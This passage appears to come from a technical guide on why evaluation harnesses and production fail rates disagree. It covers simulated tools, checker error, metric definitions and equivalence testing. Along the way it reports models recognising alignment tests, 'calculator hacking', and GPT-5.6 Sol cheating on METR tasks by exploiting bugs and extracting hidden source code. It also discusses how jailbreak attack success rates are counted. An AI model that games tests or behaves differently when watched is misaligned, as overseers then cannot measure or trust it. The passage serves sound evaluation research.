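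A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). These appeared in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about oversight more generally, which they call metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of production conversations and in 62% to 76% of those test samples. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of production on all three measures.

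OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. This awareness can make a low fail rate almost uninformative. The evaluation company Apollo, quoted in the AI publication Transformer, did not regard the low rate of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model so often recognised the tests.

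Real use can also look like a test to a model. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one participant wrote that models mention evaluation when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real and simulated conversations. Removing all such errors and unexpected changes from a harness would therefore make it less like production.

However, realistic conversations do not guarantee an accurate rate. GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as evaluations about as often as real ones, yet the same general method produced the 21-fold error on calculator hacking for GPT-5.4.

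### Simulating tools

Tools are harder to reproduce than conversations. An AI agent working on software may make hundreds of calls to read files, run commands and contact other services, and each result depends on the state of the system at the time. A harness usually cannot recreate all of this. If an unreleased model is tested on the live systems instead, it could leak data or damage files, which are harms the test is meant to predict.

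Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, all with the full state of the code available. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and it also simulated the tools when GPT-5.5 repeated the final turn.

To judge the realism, they showed another GPT-5.4-based model one real and one simulated version of the same turn and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. The researchers then gave the simulator four more resources:

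- the original conversation, so that an identical call could receive an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them;
- read-only access to network services.

With all four resources, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Each resource also seemed to help on its own.

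This result depends on the judge, since a stronger model or a human engineer might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The original conversation also becomes less useful as a model departs from its predecessor's approach, because the new model makes tool calls whose results were never recorded. A simulator may therefore work better for small changes than for the new abilities that developers most want to test.

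The study also regenerated only one turn at a time. This seemed to matter little in ChatGPT, since preliminary experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement. It may matter more for agents that work for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one such model revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

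### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators cannot sample private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could be used instead. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators offered free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the transcripts. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations.

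Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent production data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower fail rate, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. When the checker could not see this reasoning, the average error on the misleading-conduct categories was a factor of 3.1 rather than 2.5, though the difference could be due to chance.

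Old inputs can still bring out new faults. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prefixes as in deployment, although the conversations predate the model by more than a year.

WildChat is a much weaker guide to tool use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. In six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than in the rest. Their average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, was 3.6 times, so the figure of 37 probably reflects a few extreme misses. An auditor could use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot fails, but should not use it for a coding agent.

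### One model on two harnesses

On the same day in September 2026, two harnesses gave very different scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other.

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. On the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations to fit the context window, which is known as compaction. The two harnesses' best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap is about as large when the settings match. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter harness.

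The choice of harness also changed the apparent effect of an intervention. Raising Astra's reasoning setting from none to maximum added 27.5 percentage points on the Standard harness but only 1.9 on the Provider Adapter, where there was almost no room to improve. A developer who tested only on the Provider Adapter would conclude that the setting hardly affects the score.

OpenAI had already investigated the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. ChatGPT and Codex keep the reasoning and use compaction. When OpenAI enabled both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the later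 results from ARC Prize also show a large gain when a model keeps its reasoning.

The low scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize uses the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own features, so it is the better guide to how Astra performs in a product that keeps its reasoning. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which TNW admits it also published. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

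### When production is the faulty side

A mismatch can also arise when production changes but the harness still tests a healthy version of the system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run Claude, which made some of its replies worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in the code that selects each next word, sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration.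 Whether it occurred depended on factors such as how many requests the system processed together and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

Anthropic says that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. If a model writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, the finished program can pass a test even though the user had a slower and more confusing session. The company also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they could detect routing faults that an evaluation reaching the model by a different route would miss.

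A similar problem occurred in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product at first reproduced the problems users described. One cause was a new line in the system prompt that told Claude to keep its text short. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing. But engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

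Another cause was a bug that, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn. A harness that runs its tasks without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only on internal servers, also made the bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic. The company now intends to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

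## How mismatched checkers produce misleading comparisons

A harness can generate the same replies as production and still report a misleading fail rate. It may count something different from what the production figure counts, or its checker may make mistakes that distort the comparison between the old and new systems.

### Rates that count different things

Suppose the order assistant tries again whenever the production validator rejects a reply, up to three attempts in all. The harness records a failure for every rejected attempt, but the company's dashboard records one only when all three attempts fail. If 8% of attempts fail and the attempts are independent, the share of requests that fail is

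0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.000512,

or about 0.05%. Developers could reasonably label both figures "fail rate", yet they differ by a factor of 156 and neither contains a mistake.

The size of an improvement also depends on whether failures are counted per attempt or per request. If a request fails only when three independent attempts all fail, halving the failure rate per attempt from 8% to 4% cuts the failure rate per request to an eighth of what it was.

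Real attempts are rarely independent, since a request that fails once will probably fail again. Suppose 10% of requests fail on 80% of attempts and the rest never fail. Then 8% of first attempts fail, and about 5% of requests (0.1 × 0.8³) fail all three attempts. If attempts were independent with the same 8% failure rate, only about 0.05% of requests (0.08³) would fail all three. A team therefore cannot convert between the first-attempt and three-attempt failure rates from totals alone, and has to record which attempts belong to the same request.

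Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same mismatch in published research on attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attacker gets a model to comply. One earlier study had reported a rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Its researchers generated one reply per request for the rival method, but 392 for their own (eight under each of 49 sampling settings), and then used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392 for the judge.

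The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies succeeded, while the 31% is the success rate with one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. We can't tell from these two numbers whether the newer method is better.

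They then measured how much the method of counting successes mattered. For 100 requests, they drew 49 replies under each of the 49 settings from two Llama 2 chat models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the rate at which at least one of the 49 replies succeeded rose as the settings became more random.

The share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 tries can rise while the success rate of a single reply stays the same. Suppose that under a predictable setting, a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and always refuses the other 80. Both rates are 20%. Under a more random setting, the model might comply with each request 20% of the time. The single-reply rate is still 20%, but almost every request now succeeds at least once in 49 tries.

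Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use even a precise-sounding name like "Top-1" for two different quantities. Some count a request as a success if any variant of an attack works on it. Others calculate a success rate for each variant and report the highest. If ten variants each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 10%. Papers often leave the definition ambiguous and omit the calculation from their code. Readers usually cannot correct the comparison unless the researchers logged every reply.

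### Deciding what counts as a failure

Evaluators can agree on the unit and still disagree about which results are failures. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

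GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
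| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, from the same model on the same tasks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the doubtful attempts was not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably.

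Scoring every model by the same rule does not solve the problem if one model cheats more than another. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness, so the choice of rule probably affects its score more than other models' scores. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would seem far ahead.

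METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also believes that prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats, so a harness with different instructions might have produced a different spread.

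### The rate a checker reports

Once developers have fixed the unit and the definition of failure, they still have to allow for the checker's mistakes. A checker flags some of the real failures and some of the acceptable replies. If p is the true fail rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the harness will on average report

h = d × p + a × (1 − p).

Suppose a checker has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. An intervention halves the true fail rate, from 8% to 4%. Out of 1,000 replies, the checker then flags these:

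| | Real failures flagged | Acceptable replies flagged | Reported fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, true rate 8% | 72 of 80 | 92 of 920 | 16.4% |
| After, true rate 4% | 36 of 40 | 96 of 960 | 13.2% |
| After, if false alarms also rise to 0.15 | 36 of 40 | 144 of 960 | 18.0% |

If the checker's error rates are the same before and after the intervention, the harness reports a fall from 16.4% to 13.2%, so a halving of the true rate looks like a reduction of about a fifth. If the intervention also raises the false-alarm rate to 0.15, the reported rate rises to 18.0%, and the behaviour appears to have got worse when it actually improved.

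Rearranging the formula makes the cause easier to see:

h = a + J × p,

where J is Youden's J, or d − a. The false-alarm rate sets a floor. Even if the developers removed every real failure, this checker would still report 10%, so a perfect fix would seem to cut the fail rate by only 39%.

False alarms also make a real effect harder to tell from chance. With 1,000 replies before the change and 1,000 after, a true fall from 8% to 4% is nearly four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The reported fall from 16.4% to 13.2% is only about twice its standard error. The developers would need about three and a half times as many replies for equally strong evidence from this checker.

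Developers who know the checker's error rates can invert the formula to estimate the true rate. But they need the error rates for both systems, since these may differ.

### Whether a constant error cancels out

The argument that equal errors cancel out of the difference between two fail rates is partly right. With p₀ and p₁ as the true rates and h₀ and h₁ as the reported ones, subtraction gives

h₁ − h₀ = J × (p₁ − p₀)

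when the detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both conditions. The floor a disappears. If J is positive, an improvement still looks like an improvement, though its size shrinks by J. In the worked example J is 0.8, so a true fall of 4 percentage points appears as 3.2. When J is 0 the harness reports no difference on average, whatever the truth, and when J is negative it reports the wrong direction.

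A checker that misses the same share of failures in two groups will understate the absolute difference between them, but it can still report the relative difference fairly accurately, only if it raises almost no false alarms. For example, a checker that detects 60% of failures and never raises a false alarm would report a fall from 8% to 4% as one from 4.8% to 2.4%, which is still a halving. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups, for this reason. Its judges wrongly flagged at most 3 of 200 items and missed many more real cases, but an equal loss of detection nearly cancels out of an odds ratio when the outcome is rare.

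But false alarms also distort relative changes most when the outcome is rare. If the same checker has a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it reports a fall from about 6.2% to 3.8%, so the halving appears as a 38% reduction. A team that wants to report relative changes needs to know that its false-alarm rate is small compared with the fail rate.

A checker's error rates can change even when the checker itself does not. For example, a checker might catch every failure on single-item orders but only half of those on multi-item orders, and raise no false alarms. Before a change, the assistant produces 40 failures of each kind in 1,000 replies, so the true failure rate is 8% and the checker reports 6%. The change prevents 20 single-item failures but causes 30 new multi-item ones. The true rate rises to 9%, while the reported rate falls to 5.5%.

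The checker in this example would treat any given reply the same way before and after the change. Its overall detection rate still fell from 75% to 61%, because more of the failures were of the kind it tends to miss. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. A judge whose accuracy depends only on the task and the outcome can still distort or reverse a comparison if its accuracy differs between the tasks the new version gains and those it loses.

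### When the error changes with the system

Epidemiologists have studied differential error since at least the 1950s, because a medical test may miss a disease more often in one group of patients than in another. When a checker's error rates differ between the old system's outputs and the new system's, the reported effect becomes

h₁ − h₀ = J₀ × (p₁ − p₀) + (d₁ − d₀) × p₁ + (a₁ − a₀) × (1 − p₁).

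J₀ is the checker's J on the unchanged system. In the worked example, the true improvement lowers the reported fail rate by 3.2 points, while the extra false alarms raise it by 0.05 × 0.96, or 4.8 points. The reported rate therefore rises by 1.6 points, from 16.4% to 18.0%.

After the intervention there are 24 acceptable replies for every real failure, so by the same formula a change in the false-alarm rate affects the measured failure rate 24 times as much as an equal change in the detection rate. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 13.3% would completely hide the halving of real failures. The detection rate would have to rise by 80 percentage points to do the same, which is impossible because it starts at 90%. In the structured-data example, intervention B raised the false-alarm rate from 13% to about 19%, which outweighed its halving of the real failures.

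Small improvements are the easiest to misreport, because the checker's error does not shrink with the size of the improvement. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the true fail rate drops from 37% to 35% and the judge detects 95% of failures. If the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 13% on the new outputs, the reported fail rate rises by 0.25 percentage points. Schultzberg points out that running more test cases makes this wrong result more precise without correcting it. A confidence interval around the reported difference does not reveal the error either, because it covers only chance variation and assumes that the checker treats both systems alike.

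Reporting one overall accuracy figure does not help either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on each system's outputs, but it reports a failure rate of 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. Those numbers imply that it detects 90% of failures on the first system with a false-alarm rate of 30%, and 76% on the second with a false-alarm rate of 16%. The judge therefore errs towards "fail" on the first system and towards "pass" on the second. J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) is 0.6 for both, so comparing J would not reveal the problem.

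### Differential error in real evaluations

Published studies show signs of the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful. Its researchers noted that this rarely happened with other models. In another study, attack success rates fell as the tested model's replies got longer. Extra text at the end of a harmful reply seldom makes it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's accuracy varied with length.

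Changing the judge can also change which model looks safer. For one attack, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. If both judges have a positive J and the reversal isn't due to chance, at least one must have had different error rates on the two models. Otherwise, both judges would have ranked the models in the same order. The scores alone are not enough to tell which judge was wrong.

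Li traced one such reversal to its probable cause. The test compared two customer-service agents, one built on GPT-4o and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on simulated retail conversations. GPT-4o did 9.0 percentage points worse on the benchmark's own check, which tests whether the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

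The agents were instructed not to call a tool in the same turn as writing to the customer. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database check doesn't cover the rule, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, was prompted to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. It rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in about 32% of those rejections. It never cited the rule when it rejected a successful GPT-4o conversation.

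The rule explains only part of the gap, since the judge gave other reasons for most of the rejections. Enforcing the policy may also have been reasonable, because a company whose production validator rejects such turns might want this judge. But a company whose validator checks only the database would have chosen the worse agent, and the narrow interval would have made that choice look safe.

Li also tested how judges affect decisions about upgrades, using data from 35 coding agents that had tried to fix real software faults. The projects' own tests were the reference standard. Three judges were given each fault and the proposed fix, but not the test results. Across 20 pairs of old and new versions, this gave 60 comparisons. In eight of them, the judge's results showed a statistically clear improvement that the test results did not. One change to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered the success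 rate by 0.4 points according to the tests, but raised it by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges.

Six of these eight upgrades also had a positive estimate on the tests, so the results do not prove that the upgrades were worthless. No judge reported a clear improvement where the tests showed a clear decline. But differential error was common. Li detected it in 32 of the 60 comparisons, but in only about 1% of those using simulated judges that treated every agent alike on the same task.

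The better an agent did on the tests, the more likely the judges were to accept its failed fixes, even when Li compared agents on the same tasks. One judge, GPT-5 mini, accepted 9.5% of the failed fixes from one agent and 90% of those from another. A more capable model may write wrong code that looks right, though Li found only an association. The same pattern appeared among eight agents that were built on different software and worked on the same set of faults.

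If this holds generally, a harness with a language-model judge will tend to exaggerate the benefit of a stronger model. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite bias when each judge marked other models' answers against its own. The judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and too little to more accurate models. The results may differ because the tasks were different, since comparing an answer with one's own differs from reviewing code. Developers therefore cannot assume they know the direction of their checker's bias, and the study recommends measuring the checker's errors separately for each combination of judge and model.

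Li's reference standard also has faults. In a sample of fixes that failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, another language model disputed 23% of the failures. This model saw the official fix but not the test results. It did not dispute stronger agents' failures more often, which suggests that bad tests do not explain the pattern. But it could make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human engineers have yet reviewed the fixes.

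A checker's error rate can differ between prompts even when the models stay the same. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, using several prompts, and counted how often they made unsupported claims. The automatic checker had a high overall F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, of 0.916 out of 1. But its false-alarm rate was 2.6% for one prompt and 33.3% for another.

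Those two rates come from only 38 and 21 acceptable replies, and Crayton's statistical tests could not rule out chance. A larger comparison of 300 matched cases, each pairing the same model and question under different prompts, gives firmer evidence of distortion. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral one according to the checker, but the difference was 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and the interval included zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction, and none reversed.

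The reference labels in Crayton's study came from language models rather than people, so the study shows that two automatic methods disagree about the size of an effect but cannot confirm the true size. Crayton estimates that detecting differential error, in this case a 10-point difference between false-alarm rates of around 20% to 30%, takes about 292 acceptable replies per prompt. The main audit had 48 replies of all kinds per prompt.

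## Testing whether harness and production agree

When a harness reports 20% failures and production records 8%, the gap may come from the checker, the way the harness generates replies or the test requests. Developers can separate these causes with three runs of the unchanged system.

### Three runs that locate a mismatch

1. Run the harness's checker on stored production replies that already have a verdict from the production validator. The replies are identical, so every disagreement comes from the checker.
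2. Have the deployed model answer the stored production requests again inside the harness, and score the new replies with the production validator. The requests and the validator match production, so any gap beyond chance comes from generation, which includes the prompt, the sampling settings and the tools.
3. Run the whole harness, with its own test requests, generation and checker.

For the order assistant with the faulty parser, the checker rejects 200 of the 1,000 stored replies (20%), although the validator rejected only 80 (8%). The validator rejects about 8% of the regenerated replies, so generation works as it does in production. The whole harness also rejects 20%, so the test requests don't add to the discrepancy. The developers should repair the parser.

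Other faults would give other patterns:

| Checker on stored replies | Validator on regenerated replies | Whole harness | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 20% | Checker |
| 8% | 20% | 20% | Generation |
| 8% | 8% | 20% | Test requests |
| 20% | 3% | 8% | Checker and generation, with errors that cancel |

The last row is the reason to do all three runs even if the whole harness already matches production.

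The third pattern can mislead if production stores replies only after it has stripped the code-block markers. The faulty parser would then accept the stored replies, and the validator would strip the markers from the regenerated ones. The fault would appear only in the full run, so developers would blame the test requests. They can avoid this by storing the raw text of each reply, or by running the whole harness again on stored production requests.

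Williams and colleagues used the second run to separate environment error from input error in ChatGPT. The result of that run varies by chance because the model writes new replies. If the true failure rate is 8%, a batch of 1,000 replies will usually contain between 63 and 97 failures.

A team that has the model's weights can check generation more closely. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method for verifying that a provider is running a model correctly. With randomness switched off, the verifier reruns the model on a finished reply and checks whether the provider chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at each position. This gives a token-by-token comparison rather than a single fail rate for the whole batch.

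### Running the harness twice

Some gaps between harness and production arise because the harness gives different results for the same system. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, describe tests for an agent that takes food and drink orders. They ran the whole test suite many times in one session, and an order placed during one pass was still in the system during the next. Tests that listed existing orders then failed, regardless of what the researchers had changed. They found the problem only when they ran the unchanged system twice and got different results. They now start each pass with a fresh copy of the software.

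Language-model judges are another source of variation in scores. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* reports that at Airbnb, the same judge's scores varied by about 1% between runs on the same data, when the real improvements were only 1% to 3%. Airbnb now stores each score and reuses it when the same output recurs. This makes runs comparable, but any error in the judge's first score persists.

Running the harness twice on the unchanged system shows how much its results vary between runs. If the fail rate differs by a percentage point, the developers cannot use a single run to show that the harness agrees with production to within half a point.

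### Running the validator's own code

The easiest way to remove a mismatch between the checker and the production validator is to use the validator's code as the checker. Several differences can survive this:

- The harness may hold an older version of the code or its schema, so teams should record the version with every verdict.
- The same code may receive different text, for example if the harness omits the step that strips code-block markers.
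- Production may count a failure only after three attempts, while the harness counts every rejected attempt.
- The validator may look something up. If it checks that an order number exists, a test database with different orders will produce different verdicts.

Tests of separate components tend to miss these faults. Saberidokht lists examples that appear only when the parts run together, such as a preprocessing step that truncates a field the model relied on. Airbnb sends a small set of inputs through the entire production path for every release candidate. The set follows the mix of real traffic but includes extra cases from rare languages, unusual input types and past incidents. Its raw fail rate therefore won't match production's unless the team weights the cases by their share of real traffic.

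A team can also move code from the harness into production. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests logging the harness's checks in production and investigating when the two sets of results diverge. This gives the team a new comparison every day, but a mistake in the shared code will affect both sides equally and go unnoticed.

### Agreement reply by reply

Equal totals can hide a great deal of disagreement. Suppose checkers A and B each flag 80 of the same 1,000 replies, but only 20 of those replies are the same. A two-by-two table shows all four combinations:

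| | B flags | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| A accepts | 60 | 860 | 920 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Both checkers give a fail rate of 8%, but they disagree on 120 replies, more than either of them flagged. They agree on the other 88%, which is less than the 92% agreement with A that a checker would get by never flagging anything.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

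κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If A and B each flagged 8% of replies at random, they would both flag 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% and both accept 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64%. Chance agreement is therefore 85.28%, and

κ = (0.88 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) ≈ 0.18.

The faulty parser and the production validator also disagree on 120 of 1,000 replies, but their kappa is 0.52. By this measure, they agree better than A and B do, even though their fail rates are 20% and 8% and those of A and B are identical. The parser is also easier to repair, because all 120 of its disagreements run in one direction and share one cause. A and B disagree in both directions, which suggests at least two causes.

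Kappa depends on how common failures are. A checker with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has a kappa of about 0.88 when 8% of replies fail, but only 0.57 when 0.8% do. The same checker could therefore pass a fixed kappa threshold on one product and fail it on another. Teams should report the four counts alongside kappa and read the replies on which the two checks disagree.

If both checks are fixed rules, developers can expect them to agree on every stored reply and can find the cause of any disagreement. A language-model judge will never match perfectly, so developers who use one have to decide how much disagreement to accept.

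### Showing that two rates are close enough

Regenerated replies have no matching originals, so developers have to compare rates. A non-significant difference between the rates does not show that the harness agrees with production, because a test on a small sample can miss a real difference. Many developers would conclude that it does, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls a fundamental misinterpretation.

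If 8 of 100 production replies fail and 16 of 100 harness replies fail, the harness failure rate is twice the production rate, yet the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p ≈ 0.08). The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +17 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with a harness that overstates the failure rate by 17 points. Counting a non-significant result as a pass would also give a team an incentive to test as few replies as possible, because a smaller sample is less likely to reveal a real difference.

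Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the equivalence margin unless the data rule this out. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, explains the usual procedure of two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the harness rate is too high by at least the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is too low by at least the margin. The two rates count as equivalent only if both hypotheses are rejected. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* gives a simple way to do this with a confidence interval. For tests at the 5% level, the 90% interval for the gap must lie entirely inside the margin.

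The sample has to be large. With n replies on each side and a fail rate near 8%, the 95% interval for the difference extends in each direction by

1.96 × √(2 × 0.08 × 0.92 / n).

Measuring the gap to within one percentage point requires an n of about 5,700. But a sample of that size will often fail a test with a one-point margin. The 90% interval extends about 0.84 points on either side of the observed gap, so the observed gap must be smaller than 0.16 points to pass. Even if the harness and production had the same true rate, the test would pass only about a quarter of the time.

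A team that wants a sound harness to pass more often needs more replies:

| Equivalence margin | Replies per side for an 80% chance of passing, if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,200 |
| 1 point | 12,600 |
| 0.5 points | 50,400 |

These figures assume that replies are independent, which they may not be if many come from the same customer. If the validator has already scored a very large number of production replies, the production rate is known almost exactly, and the harness needs only about 6,300 replies for a one-point margin.

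Comparing two checkers on the same stored replies requires even fewer replies, because only their disagreements add uncertainty. If the checkers disagree on 10 of 1,000 replies, split evenly, the 95% interval for the gap between them is about ±0.6 percentage points.

### Choosing the margin

*Making 'null effects' informative* recommends starting from the smallest difference that would matter. In its example, patients with lower back pain mark their pain on a line 100 millimetres long. They begin to say they feel slightly better at a difference of 9 millimetres, so researchers can treat anything smaller as negligible.

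For a harness, the relevant difference is the improvement that developers hope to measure. If a team accepts a gap between harness and production on the unchanged system, an intervention that happens to remove the cause of that gap could produce a false effect of the same size, much as intervention A did for the order assistant. A two-point margin is therefore useless to a team looking for a two-point improvement. A half-point margin would limit this kind of false effect to a quarter of the improvement, but would require about 50,000 replies per side.

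Teams that cannot get that many can still use the harness to look for larger effects, as Zavattari and colleagues did when their harness and production agreed to within 8 points.

### Rare failures

Margins in percentage points are too coarse when failures are rare. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, or 0.035%. A harness that never produced this failure would be off by only 0.035 points and would pass with a one-point margin. A harness that produced it 20 times as often as production would also pass.

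A margin for rare failures should be a ratio, such as requiring the harness's rate to be within a factor of two of production's. But the precision of a ratio depends on the number of failures, which may be very small. At a rate of 35 failures per 100,000 replies, a run of 10,000 replies contains 3.5 failures on average, and about 3% of such runs would contain none. If a run contained four, the 95% interval for the true rate would extend from about 11 to 102 per 100,000, a ninefold range.

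If the harness and production have the same true failure rate, a team needs about 36 failures from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates agree within a factor of two. At this failure rate, that takes roughly 100,000 replies from each. Showing agreement within a factor of 1.5 takes about 300,000 from each.

Williams and colleagues asked whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. With about 700,000 production conversations, they could then rule out new kinds that occurred at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. A rarer failure could still affect many ChatGPT users. The main evidence that the audit can detect new misbehaviour is that it would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common failure, in past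 data.

Testing the checker on rare failures takes less work, because stored replies already have verdicts. Developers can select every reply that the validator rejected in the past month, add a random sample of those it accepted, and measure the checker's detection and false-alarm rates separately. They need to reweight the sample before estimating an overall fail rate from it, because they chose its share of failures.

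### Totals that hide a broken part

A harness can match the overall failure rate and still be wrong about every kind of request. In production, the order assistant fails on 5% of single-item orders and 35% of multi-item orders, which make up a tenth of all orders. A harness that reported 6% and 26% for the same mix would give the correct overall rate, 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 26% = 8%. If a change then halved the failures on multi-item orders, the harness would report a drop of 1.3 percentage points when the true drop was 1.75.

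*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that pooling groups of cases on which an evaluator behaves differently produces an estimate for a population that does not exist. In the example above, the overall 8% is correct, but the two rates it combines are wrong, so it will stop being correct as soon as the mix of orders changes.

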